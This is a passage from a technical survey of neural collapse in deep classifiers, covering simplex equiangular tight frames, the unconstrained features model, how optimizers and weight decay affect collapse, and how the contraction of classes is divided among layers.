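No other arrangement keeps the closest pair further apart. The squared length of a sum can't be negative, so the average cosine between K vectors of length 1 is at least −1/(K − 1), and the closest pair has at least the average cosine. The equally spaced arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF:

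| Classes | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° |
| 4 | −1/3 | 109.5° |
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | −1/9 | 96.4° |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | −1/999 | 90.06° |

One can construct a simplex equiangular tight frame for K classes by taking the unit vectors along K coordinate axes, subtracting their average from each, and multiplying the results by √(K/(K − 1)). For three classes, this gives (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), each divided by √6.

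In a perfect simplex, all class means are equally far apart, so the mean for CIFAR-10's cats is as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two class means in a simplex is −1/999, so they are almost at right angles. But random directions in a layer of 4,096 features are also almost at right angles, with a cosine typically about 1/64 in magnitude. A small deviation from −1/999 is therefore weak evidence that training has arranged the ImageNet classes in a simplex. A decrease in this deviation during training is stronger evidence.

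### The 2020 experiments

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used three architectures, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and adapted the depth to the dataset. For CIFAR-10 they used VGG13, ResNet18 and DenseNet40, and for ImageNet VGG19, ResNet152 and DenseNet201. They trained each architecture with 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they kept the network with the lowest final test error, so the published curves come from 21 networks.

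Each class within a dataset had the same number of images, 600 for ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training the network on randomly cropped or mirrored copies of images. Training lasted 300 passes through the data for ImageNet and 350 for the other datasets. Because some images have wrong labels that a network may never fit, the researchers defined the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy reached 99.6% on ImageNet and 99.9% on the other datasets.

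They tracked six quantities, each of which is zero at full collapse:

| Quantity | Trend during training |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the lengths, divided by their average | Fell |
| Standard deviation of the cosines between classes | Approached zero |
| Average distance of the cosines from −1/(K − 1) | Approached zero |
| Squared distance between the weights and the class means, after rescaling both | Fell |
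| Fuzziness divided by K | Fell, and kept falling well into the terminal phase |
| Share of test images on which the network and the nearest-class-mean rule disagree | Approached zero |

They computed the first three for both the class means and the weight vectors. They report these trends on all the datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the classes shrank further on some datasets than on others. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that fuzziness divided by K fell to about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST but stayed above 1 on ImageNet.

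A value of 1 implies less separation between classes when there are ten of them than when there are a thousand. Suppose the class means form a simplex and the within-class variance equals the between-class variance in every direction that the means span. Two class means are then √(2K) within-class standard deviations apart, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes this distance is 4.5, and the classes would overlap slightly. With a thousand it is 45, and they would be clearly separate. A network can therefore have a value above 1 on ImageNet and still label 99.6% of its training images correctly, even though its classes are far from being single points. In this example, a typical image is about as far from its class mean as the class mean is from the overall mean.

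Han and colleagues repeated the experiments using the squared error between scores and labels as the loss, and again found all four properties on five datasets, including CIFAR-10. They left out ImageNet and CIFAR-100, where this loss requires extra rescaling. They also split the loss into parts and found that the part due to the arrangement of the class means shrank fastest. The networks first spread the means out evenly and then pulled each class towards its mean.

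### Why two of the properties imply the others

Papyan and colleagues proved that the third and fourth properties follow from the first two if the last layer is the best linear classifier for its features. Let M be the matrix whose columns are the vectors μ_k − μ_G, and W the matrix whose rows are the weights w_k. For the squared error, a formula published by Webb and Lowe in 1990 gives the best weights as W = MᵀΣ_T⁺/K, where Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B is the total covariance. The proof then takes four steps:

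1. If Σ_W is zero, Σ_T equals Σ_B, which is MMᵀ/K. The formula simplifies to W = M⁺.
2. The means of a simplex spread equally in K − 1 directions, so the pseudoinverse of M is just a multiple of its transpose. Each w_k is therefore α(μ_k − μ_G) for some constant α, which is the third property.
3. Apart from a constant that is the same for all classes, the score of class k is now α⟨μ_k − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩.
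4. The squared distance ‖h − μ_k‖² equals ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨μ_k − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_k − μ_G‖². The first term does not depend on k, and the last is the same for every class because the lengths are equal. The class with the highest score is therefore the one with the closest mean.

For cross-entropy, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if the features are fixed and linearly separable, gradient descent almost always leads to the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. When the features have collapsed to their class means and these means form a simplex, the weights of this classifier are proportional to the class means.

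The last two steps hold for any feature vector h, including that of a new image. But agreement with the nearest-class-mean rule is poor evidence for the other three properties. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* reports that networks agreed with the rule whenever their training accuracy approached 100%, whether or not the other measures showed collapse.

### Equally spaced means as a code

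Papyan and colleagues also asked which class means would be best if one could choose them freely, and treated this as a problem of sending messages over a noisy line. The sender picks one of K equally likely codewords μ_k, which play the role of the class means. The receiver gets h = μ_k + z, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and guesses the codeword with a linear classifier. Codewords can have length at most 1, because without a limit one could make errors arbitrarily rare by moving the codewords further apart.

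When the noise is very small, nearly all errors are confusions between the two closest codewords. If these are a distance D apart, the noise must carry the signal at least D/2 towards the wrong one, which has a probability of roughly exp(−D²/(8σ²)). The best code therefore makes the smallest distance as large as possible. In a simplex, D² is 2K/(K − 1) for every pair, so

probability of error ≈ exp(−β/σ²), with β = K/(4(K − 1))

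Papyan and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of codewords reaches the simplex's value of β. That value is 0.375 for three classes, 0.278 for ten and 0.2503 for a thousand, compared with 0.25 for codewords at right angles to each other. The simplex therefore has almost no advantage over right angles on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

The argument assumes that the noise is Gaussian, vanishingly small, equal in all directions and the same for every class. If the noise is unequal, the simplex may not be the best arrangement. Take three classes in a plane, with means of length 1 and noise of standard deviation 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. If we measure distance relative to this noise, the two closest means of a simplex are at most 1.00 apart in any rotation. Means at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are all at least 1.05 apart. In real networks, the remaining variation also differs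 between classes. Zhu and colleagues found that features on ImageNet vary more in classes with lower accuracy.

The network also already classifies the training images correctly, so there are no errors on them for this code to prevent. The argument matters for new images only if they scatter around the class means as the noise does. It also doesn't explain how training finds the simplex. Later proofs address that question using the unconstrained features model.

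### Unequal classes and very many classes

The standard geometry requires balanced classes. When some classes have more images than others, each class still shrinks to its mean in the theoretical models, but the lengths and angles depend on the class sizes. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work proved a result called minority collapse: if a dataset has only large and small classes and the ratio of their sizes exceeds a threshold, the weight vectors of all the small classes merge into one. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves a similar result for contrastive learning, which trains features by comparing images with each other.

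Li and colleagues proved that averaging the loss within each class, and then across classes, restores the simplex. With 5,000 cat images and 50 truck images, each truck image then counts 100 times as much as each cat image. Classes that have weight vectors but no training images all end up with the same vector, at right angles to the rest. These theorems describe the lowest possible loss when the features can be any vectors of length 1, so they don't guarantee that a real network reaches it.

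The simplex also needs at least K − 1 feature dimensions, because its K equally spaced vectors span that many. In a plane, for example, at most three vectors can all be equally far apart. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) therefore lists among its conditions that the number of classes is at most the number of features plus one. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 last-layer features, so it can't arrange the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a simplex.

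*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) reports that features still collapse beyond this limit, but to other geometric figures. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) found that when there are far more classes than feature dimensions, the classes end up positioned so that the smallest margin between one class and all the others is as large as possible.

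### Current training recipes

Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, notes that most follow-up studies trained their networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), as Papyan and colleagues had done. Many networks are now trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* compares six optimizers in about 3,900 runs, using small ResNets and VGGs on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained with SGD or Adam, AdamW's predecessor, came close to collapse, but those trained with AdamW did not.

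Adam and AdamW differ in how they apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Adam adds the decay to the gradient before adjusting the step sizes, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately. This difference affects the sum of the K weight vectors w_k. The class means, measured from their average, sum to zero, so weight vectors that align with them must also sum to zero. The cross-entropy gradients for the weight vectors always sum to zero, so under SGD only the decay changes the sum of the weights, which shrinks to zero exponentially. A simplified version of AdamW uses only the signs of the gradients, so each of the K − 1 small gradients in one direction has as much effect as the one large gradient that should balance them. The sum of the weights then settles at a nonzero value.

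AdamW mainly prevents the weights from aligning with the class means. The AdamW run with the best alignment had an alignment error of 0.49, compared with 0.17 in the best Adam run. Yet its fuzziness divided by K was lower, at 0.01 compared with 0.04, and its class means were closer to a simplex. The four properties can therefore occur separately, and a network can contract its classes without reaching full collapse. Two SGD runs that differed only in momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, reached almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse.

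Large datasets and shorter training leave more variation within the classes. Zhu and colleagues compare an image's typical distance from its class mean with the length of that mean, measured from the origin. They report an average ratio of about 0.33 for ImageNet and 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 that they trained on MNIST. On ImageNet, the weight vectors had nearly equal lengths but unequal angles. Zhu and colleagues attribute the incomplete collapse to the difficulty of the task, to data augmentation, which adds variation within each class, and to stopping training once validation accuracy no longer improves. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 after a standard number of training steps on Waterbirds (images of birds) and CelebA (celebrity faces).

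*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* rejects the claim that each class collapses to a single point, citing measurements of feature layers. Cohen and colleagues' results support this for AlexNet on ImageNet, where the classes were still far from single points in the last hidden layer. These results are consistent with the near-complete collapse on MNIST, where the task is easier and training continued long after the errors had disappeared.

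## Why the training loss favours collapsed classes

Once a network labels every training image correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further by scaling up its last-layer weights, which widens every gap between scores. The features stay as spread out as before, so the loss can fall without the images of a class moving closer together. Contraction helps lower the total loss when that loss also penalises large weights and features. Most training recipes include such a penalty in the form of weight decay, and the leading theory of neural collapse describes the trade-off between cross-entropy and this penalty in a model that leaves out almost everything else.

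### The unconstrained features model

The model cuts off all the layers that compute the last-layer features and lets training move the features directly. Each training image has its own vector, which can end up anywhere. The only other variables are the weights and constants of the final classifier. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) introduced this simplification, and Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied a version close to ordinary training. With N = Kn images in K classes of equal size, they minimise

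(1/N) Σ ℓ(Wh_{k,i} + b, k) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

The sum runs over all images, and ℓ(z, k) is the cross-entropy of the scores z when the correct class is k. The rows of W are the weight vectors of the classes, H contains all the feature vectors, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The three positive numbers λ set the strength of the penalties.

The model assumes that a large network can give its training images any features. It also assumes that a penalty on the features can stand in for weight decay in the layers it leaves out, because small weights in those layers limit how long the features can become. Zhu and colleagues tested the second assumption by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with penalties on only the last-layer features and the classifier. Its classes collapsed about as much as those of a network with ordinary weight decay, and its test accuracy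 was nearly the same, 77.9% compared with 78.4%.

### The averaging argument

Keep W and b fixed and consider the features of one class k. The cross-entropy is

ℓ(z, k) = log(Σⱼ exp zⱼ) − z_k

This function is convex, which means that its value halfway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points. The scores Wh + b are a linear function of h plus a constant, so the loss is convex in the features as well. By Jensen's inequality, which extends the rule for two points to any number of them,

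ℓ(Wμ_k + b, k) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Wh_{k,i} + b, k)

Replacing every feature vector in the class with the class mean μ_k therefore never raises the loss. Kothapalli credits this part of the argument, applied to a network's outputs, to Wojtowytsch and colleagues.

The effect on the penalty follows from splitting the squared lengths:

Σᵢ ‖h_{k,i}‖² = n‖μ_k‖² + Σᵢ ‖h_{k,i} − μ_k‖²

Moving each feature to its class mean removes the last term. Summed over all classes, that term is N · Tr(Σ_W), so the objective falls by at least (λ_H/2) · N · Tr(Σ_W). This decrease is greater than zero unless the features of each class already coincide, so the within-class variation must be zero at the minimum.

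For example, suppose there are two classes and the correct score exceeds the other by the first coordinate of h. Two images of the same class have the features (1, 1) and (3, −1). Their losses are 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181, and their squared lengths add up to 12. If both move to the mean (2, 0), each has a loss of 0.127 and the squared lengths add up to 8. The second coordinate doesn't affect the scores, so the drop in the loss comes entirely from the first coordinate, and only the penalty removes the variation along the second.

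With W and b fixed, the features h of every image of class k contribute to the loss through the same function, ℓ(Wh + b, k)/N + (λ_H/2)‖h‖². The penalty makes this function strictly convex, so its gradient is zero at exactly one point. All images of a class therefore have the same features whenever the gradient with respect to the features is zero, even if the classifier is far from optimal. This part of collapse doesn't require classes of equal size, and it holds for any convex loss, including the squared error.

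Collapse requires the penalty on the features. If λ_H were zero, features of the same class could differ freely in directions that W maps to zero. Without any penalties, the loss would have no minimum, because scaling up the features and weights would keep lowering it.

### From one point per class to equal spacing

The averaging argument shows that each class collapses to a single point, but it doesn't determine where the points lie. For classes of equal size, averaging a second time shows that the points are the vertices of the simplex.

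Let Z be the K × K table of scores, without the constants b, that W assigns to the K class vectors. Many pairs of weights and features produce the same Z. The cheapest pair has a total penalty of c times the sum of the singular values of Z, where c = √(nλ_Wλ_H). The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions. The rest of the argument takes four steps:

1. Both the loss and the sum of singular values are convex in Z.
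2. Because the classes have equal sizes, renaming them doesn't change the objective. By convexity, averaging Z over all possible renamings can't raise it. The averaged table has one value for all correct scores and another for all wrong ones.
3. Adding the same number to all scores of an image doesn't change the probabilities. The cheapest choice makes each image's scores add up to zero, so Z = m(I − 11ᵀ/K), where m is the gap between the correct score and each wrong one and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones.
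4. This matrix stretches K − 1 directions equally and removes the remaining one. The cheapest features that produce it form a simplex, and each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its features.

The second step fails when classes differ in size, because swapping a large class with a small one changes the objective. The simplex result therefore requires balanced data.

The penalties also determine how far the classes move apart. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

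m = log(1/c − K + 1)

and the correct class then has a probability of 1 − (K − 1)c. For ten classes of 5,000 images, λ_W = 0.01 and λ_H = 0.00001 give a gap of about 3.6 and a probability of 80%. Making both penalties a hundred times smaller raises the probability to 99.8%. If c is 1/K or more, the penalties are so strong that all weights and features shrink to zero and the classes merge.

Zhu and colleagues proved that the simplex is the only global minimum, up to rotation, when there are at least as many features as classes. They also proved that with more features than classes, every local minimum (a point where no small change lowers the objective) is global, so training in this model can't get stuck at a worse one. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the objective curves downwards in some direction, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such points.

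If the last-layer weights always form a simplex by the end of training, there should be no need to learn them. Zhu and colleagues therefore set these weights to a simplex in several ResNets before training and kept them fixed. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks were as accurate as networks with learned last-layer weights, and their features contracted as much. Fixing the last-layer weights would remove about 8% of the trainable parameters of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

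### A model without images

The main objection to the unconstrained features model is that it contains no images. It treats each feature vector as a free variable with only a label attached, so it predicts the same collapse for any labelling. If someone labelled half the cats and half the trucks in CIFAR-10 as class 1, the averaging argument would place them all at the same point. Zhu and colleagues found that sufficiently large networks do collapse on random labels, as the model predicts. But because the model leaves out the images, it can't explain why a network maps a new cat image near the training cats.

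The model might also misrepresent training. A real network can't move the features of one image independently, because changing any weight affects many images. Its weight decay penalises large weights, and the size of the weights needed to produce a given set of features depends on the images. An arrangement of features with a low penalty in the model could therefore have a high penalty in a real network. Later work has tried to add these missing parts to the model.

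### Several layers after the free features

One extension keeps the free features but places several layers after them. Tirer and Bruna proved in 2022 that collapse remains optimal with several linear layers, or with a rectifier in the model, as Wu and Mondelli report in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025). In 2023, Súkeník and colleagues extended this to any number of layers with rectifiers, but only for two classes.

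With more classes, full collapse does not always give the lowest objective. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, studied balanced classes with the squared error, no added constants, and a penalty on the free features and every weight matrix. Without added constants, full collapse means that the class means are at right angles to each other in every layer. They constructed a solution with a lower objective than full collapse for three weight matrices and at least ten classes, and for four or more weight matrices and at least six classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so in this setting three weight matrices are enough for such a solution to exist.

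The reason is the cost of passing many directions through many layers. If a chain of L matrices, including the free features, has to produce a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, the minimum total penalty is proportional to

s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …

With L = 2, the penalty is the plain sum from the original model, so ten singular values of 1 and five of 2 both give 10. With L = 6, the ten still give 10, but the five give only 6.3. As the chain gets deeper, the penalty depends less on the size of each singular value and more on how many directions the features use. Training deep models therefore favours features that use few directions, which researchers call a low-rank bias.

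Ten classes can share five directions if each class uses a different pair, since five directions form exactly ten pairs. Class {1, 2}, for example, has nonzero values only in coordinates 1 and 2. The last hidden layer has an output for each pair, which subtracts the two coordinates in that pair and adds the other three. If each nonzero value is 1, the result is 2 for classes that share no coordinate with the pair, 0 for classes that share one and −2 for the class with the same pair. The rectifier sets the −2 to zero, which makes the ten class means linearly independent, so the final classifier can fit all the labels. The means of two classes have a cosine of 1/3 if the classes share a coordinate and are at right angles if they don't, so the classes are not equally spaced, even in the last layer.

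In this model too, every optimal solution has zero within-class variation in the last layer. The averaging argument no longer works, because a rectifier between the free features and the scores makes the loss non-convex in the features, but Súkeník and colleagues proved the result another way. Suppose two images of a class had different last-layer features in an optimal solution. Giving the whole class the features of either image, without changing any weights, would keep the solution optimal. The last weight matrix would then have to be optimal for both versions, which is possible only if the two feature vectors are the same.

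Súkeník and colleagues also found low-rank class means in trained networks. They added five fully connected layers to a ResNet-20 and trained it with strong weight decay on all layers. Under full collapse, the class means would span ten dimensions in every layer, but in the third added layer they spanned only eight or nine on CIFAR-10 and five to seven on MNIST. The representations of images in the same class contracted in all five added layers. On CIFAR-10, the class means lost dimensions only when weight decay was high. In the simplified model, gradient descent often reached full collapse when weight decay was weak and the layers were wide, although the low-rank solution had a lower objective value.

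Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the result to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*. They argue that full collapse is still common because it occupies more of the loss landscape than other solutions with zero gradient. On their account, the loss explains the contraction within classes, but the arrangement of the class means also depends on where training stops.

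### Residual networks and transformers

In a plain network, every layer needs nonzero weights to pass the features on, so every layer adds to the weight penalty. In a ResNet, the shortcut lets a block with zero weights pass its input on unchanged, and such a block adds no penalty. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) used this in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* to prove a result about whole networks, with the images as input.

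A one-dimensional example shows how depth reduces the weight penalty. Suppose each block multiplies its input by 1 + x, where x is its weight, and the network has to turn 1 into e, or about 2.72. With one block, x is 1.72 and the squared weight is 2.95. With ten blocks, x is 0.105 and the squared weights add up to 0.11. With a hundred blocks, they add up to 0.01. A deep enough ResNet can therefore move the features of its training images almost anywhere for almost no penalty. Only the penalty on the last layer remains, and the problem becomes an unconstrained features model in which all feature vectors have the same length.

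The theorem states that every global minimum approaches full collapse as the number of blocks L grows, with a distance of about 1/√L apart from logarithmic factors. It applies to both cross-entropy and the squared error, and assumes that:

- the classes have equal sizes and no two training images are identical;
- each block has a single weight matrix, and weight decay doesn't depend on depth;
- a normalisation step after each block centres every feature vector and gives it a fixed length;
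- weight decay doesn't apply to the first layer or to the added constants.

For transformers, which process an image or text as a sequence of pieces, the first condition is instead that identical sequences always have the same label.

Blocks in common ResNets have two weight matrices. In the example, such a block multiplies its input by 1 + x², so x has to be about 1/√L, and the sum of the squared weights is roughly the same at any depth. Súkeník and colleagues therefore had to assume that weight decay in all layers except the last approaches zero as the network gets deeper. They found a dataset on which, without this assumption, the best solution doesn't collapse.

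They also trained small ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 passes through the data. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, deeper networks generally came closer to collapse. The theorem applies only to the best possible weights and doesn't show that training finds them. The network in the proof moves the training images to their targets one at a time, which real networks are unlikely to do.

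The theorem requires only that the images differ from each other, so it also covers random labels. It addresses the objection that the simplified model might misrepresent deep networks, but does so by showing that the content of the images stops mattering when the network is deep enough.

### Features computed from the images

Two other results concern the training process. Wu and Mondelli analysed a network with an infinitely wide hidden layer, a linear layer that computes the features, and a linear classifier. They proved that within-class variation is close to zero wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, and that noisy gradient descent with very small steps reaches such points.

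The reasoning resembles the averaging argument. Where the gradient is zero, weight decay has removed every part of the features that the classifier ignores. If the loss is also close to zero, all images of a class have nearly the same scores. Two feature vectors that give the same scores and have no ignored part must be equal.

The proof assumes the squared error, weak weight decay and a smooth, bounded nonlinearity such as tanh, which excludes the rectifier. It also assumes no nonlinearity between the features and the hidden layer's weighted sums, whereas a standard ResNet applies a rectifier just before it averages its last feature maps. The proof covers only the contraction within classes, not the spacing of the class means.

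Here the features depend on the images, but the conditions for contraction still don't restrict the labels. Wu and Mondelli needed a further condition to draw conclusions about new images, which is that flat boundaries in the input space separate each class from all the others by some margin. Under this condition, a two-stage version of the training produces collapse, and the test error approaches zero as the training set grows. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the condition, since a linear classifier on its raw pixels gets most images wrong.

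Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, proved contraction for deeper networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. Their networks end in at least two linear layers, and weight decay balances consecutive linear layers so that each produces only the directions the next one uses. The theorem requires the squared error, a smooth nonlinearity, suitable starting weights and a first layer with at least as many outputs as there are training images, which means at least 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Equal spacing needs further conditions, and the guarantee for it improves with more linear layers.

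### Weight decay and the optimizer

All these proofs rely on a penalty, and experiments confirm that weight decay matters in practice. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* combined six strengths of weight decay with six momentum values and three learning rates, in runs of 200 epochs each. The measures of collapse fell only with weight decay, and stronger decay lowered them further until the networks no longer learned. Momentum strengthened the effect of decay under SGD. Networks without weight decay might still collapse with longer training, as earlier theory predicts for a version of the unconstrained features model.

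It also matters how the optimizer applies the decay. These are the results for a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, with the change since the start of training in brackets:

| Optimizer | Weight decay | Fuzziness divided by K | Alignment error of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Added to the gradient | 0.05 (−99.3%) | 0.35 (−75%) |
| SGDW | Applied separately | 0.26 (−96.3%) | 0.80 (−44%) |
| Adam | Added to the gradient | 0.04 (−99.5%) | 0.29 (−80%) |
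| AdamW | Applied separately | 0.20 (−97.2%) | 0.78 (−45%) |

Applying weight decay separately left about five times as much within-class variation as adding it to the gradient, but even AdamW removed 97% of the initial variation. The alignment between weights and class means again worsened more. For SGDW, weaker decay may explain part of the difference, because momentum accumulates decay that is in the gradient, and a momentum of 0.9 makes it up to ten times as strong.

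These results limit the conclusion Zhu and colleagues drew from their theorem and experiments, that collapse doesn't depend on the training algorithm. They had trained a ResNet-18 with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, and all three led to collapse on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But none of the three applied weight decay separately, as AdamW does. The theorem describes the minima of the loss plus a squared penalty, and AdamW doesn't follow the gradient of that sum, even with its step sizes adjusted. Its final weights therefore need not be at one of these minima.

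### The length of the features at collapse

Rupa studied when collapse happens, as well as whether it does. The networks first trained for 200 passes on cross-entropy and then switched to the squared error. Rupa recorded the average length of the last-layer features at the moment when the ratio of traces met the criterion for collapse. For a fully connected network with five hidden layers on MNIST, with three runs per setting, the results were:

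| Weight decay | Passes until collapse | Feature length at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 380 | 1.04 |
| 0.00005 | 290 | 0.98 |
| 0.0001 | 297 | 1.08 |
| 0.0005 | No collapse | – |

Within this range, weight decay changed the speed of collapse but hardly affected the length of the features. With the strongest decay, the ratio stalled at about 0.03. Widening the layers from 128 to 1,024 outputs also sped up collapse, from 383 passes to 257, but changed the feature length by only 13%.

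The characteristic feature length depends on the combination of network and dataset. For a ResNet-20, it was 1.515 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of only 0.008 across three runs, but 5.87 on MNIST. Rupa calls this length a threshold because the features shrank to it shortly before the network met the criterion for collapse.

Rupa tested whether reaching the threshold causes collapse by multiplying the weights of the final hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 when training switched to the squared error. This changed the average feature length from 16.2 to 4.9 or 48.7. All the networks still collapsed, at lengths between 1.05 and 1.10 and after 287 to 317 passes, and the differences in timing were not statistically significant. Starting closer to the threshold didn't make the networks collapse sooner, so the length indicates collapse but doesn't cause it.

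The unconstrained features model explains roughly where this marker lies. With the squared error, the target score is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If weights and features form matching simplexes and have the same penalty λ, Rupa's calculation gives a feature length of √((1 − 1/K)(1 − λ/2)). For ten classes this is about 0.95, close to the measured values for the fully connected network, and small changes in λ barely affect it. The formula doesn't depend on the network or the images, so it can't explain the value of 5.87.

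The switch to the squared error mattered in these experiments. When Rupa trained the fully connected network on cross-entropy alone for 600 passes, the ratio never fell below 0.076 and the feature vectors stayed more than ten times as long as they are at collapse. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, switching to the squared error disrupted the features the ResNet-20 had already learned, and none of three optimizer settings led to collapse.

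## How the work is divided among the layers

The training loss depends only on the network's output scores, so it doesn't directly determine which layers bring the images of a class together. A 20-layer network could bring them together mostly in its first five layers, mostly in its last five, or evenly throughout. Researchers have reported all three patterns, partly because they trained their networks differently and partly because they measured different things.

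### The same factor at every layer

He and Su computed the separation fuzziness after every layer of fully connected ReLU networks and found that each layer multiplies it by roughly the same factor. If D₀ is the fuzziness of the raw training images and D_l their fuzziness after l layers, then

D_l ≈ ρˡ · D₀

for some number ρ between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the fuzziness then falls by the same amount at every layer, so plotting it against the layer number gives a straight line. He and Su call this the law of equi-separation.

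Most of the experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. In a 20-layer network trained with Adam, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the remaining fuzziness. Halving the fuzziness took about 3.45 layers (log 2 / log(1/0.818)). About 2% of the original fuzziness (0.818¹⁹ ≈ 0.022) was left in the last-layer features, which are the output of layer 19.

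He and Su trained networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers with three optimizers each. In these nine networks, the correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of the fuzziness was between −0.997 and −1.000. This is weaker evidence that the layers do equal work than it seems, because any steadily falling curve has a correlation close to −1. If the seven hidden layers of an 8-layer network lowered the logarithm by 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 units, the last would do 13 times as much as the first, but the correlation would still be −0.96. Even with a correlation of −0.997, the last hidden layer could do 1.6 times as much as the first if the curve bends smoothly.

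One of their own comparisons confirms this. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 in two stages, first only the early half of the layers, then only the late half. They present this network as breaking the law, but its correlation was still −0.971, compared with −0.997 after normal training. Both networks fitted all their training images. The normally trained network was more accurate on test images, at 23.9% compared with 19.7%, but this is a single pair of networks with very low accuracy.

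The straight line develops during training. In an untrained network, fuzziness can rise from layer to layer. The early layers improve first, and the later ones then catch up. In a 20-layer network, the line appeared after about 100 passes through the data, with a correlation of −0.996. The fuzziness of the last-layer features didn't settle until after 400 passes, so equal division comes before neural collapse.

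He and Su give a reason equal division could be useful, though they don't explain why training leads to it. Suppose two layers together reduce the fuzziness to 1% of its starting value. If each multiplies it by 0.1 and a disturbance of the weights raises both factors by 0.001, the final fuzziness rises by 2.0%. If the factors are 0.5 and 0.02, the same disturbance raises it by 5.2%. For any fixed total reduction, equal factors make the network least sensitive to such disturbances. They assume that a disturbance changes every layer's factor by the same amount, which they consider unlikely in practice.

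### Where the straight line bends

The networks with the clearest lines were small, with 100 outputs per layer, and were trained on only 1,000 images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. He and Su also tried five to seven learning rates for each optimizer and kept the run that followed the law best, so the correlations describe the best cases. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each output to a standard mean and variance over a small group of images. Without it, the law was often unclear even in networks that had trained well.

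On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks also followed the law, both on small single-colour images and on the full 32 × 32 pixels. He and Su then plotted the fuzziness in two convolutional networks, an AlexNet and a VGG-13, which they had modified to use 5 × 5 filters and more input channels. The plots were approximately straight lines, but He and Su give no correlations. Four VGGs closer to the standard design followed the law only roughly.

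In networks with only convolutional layers before the classifier, the line appeared only with a suitable number of channels, which was 64 on Fashion-MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. He and Su suspect that fuzziness may be the wrong measure for convolutional layers.

Residual networks don't make equal progress at each layer, but small ones do at each block. A block is the two or three layers that one shortcut bypasses. Blocks with three layers reduce fuzziness more than blocks with two. The pattern was less clear in the deeper ResNet-18, even for blocks. The law did not hold in BERT, a language model, and He and Su did not test it on ImageNet.

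Adding layers doesn't always lower the final fuzziness, because ρ can move closer to 1 as the network gets deeper. The 20-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST ended with higher fuzziness than the 8-layer ones. The best depth was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

### A theorem for deep linear networks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, proved that deep linear networks contract their classes at a constant rate. Their first version dates from 2023, and they revised it in July 2026. A deep linear network has no nonlinearity between its weight matrices, so as a whole it can only compute a linear function, but one can still ask how the matrices share the work. The theorem concerns the ratio of traces, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), and not fuzziness. It assumes K classes of n images each,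 the squared error as the loss, and the following conditions:

- The images are nearly orthonormal: as vectors, they have lengths close to 1 and are almost at right angles to each other. This requires at least as many coordinates as images.
- The weights have minimum norm: multiplied together, they give the smallest matrix that fits every training label exactly.
- The weights are balanced: the directions in which one matrix produces large outputs are those that the next matrix stretches most, and by the same factors. The last matrix may deviate slightly from this.
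- The weights are approximately low-rank: each matrix before the last stretches K directions strongly and multiplies nearly all others by about the same small factor ε.

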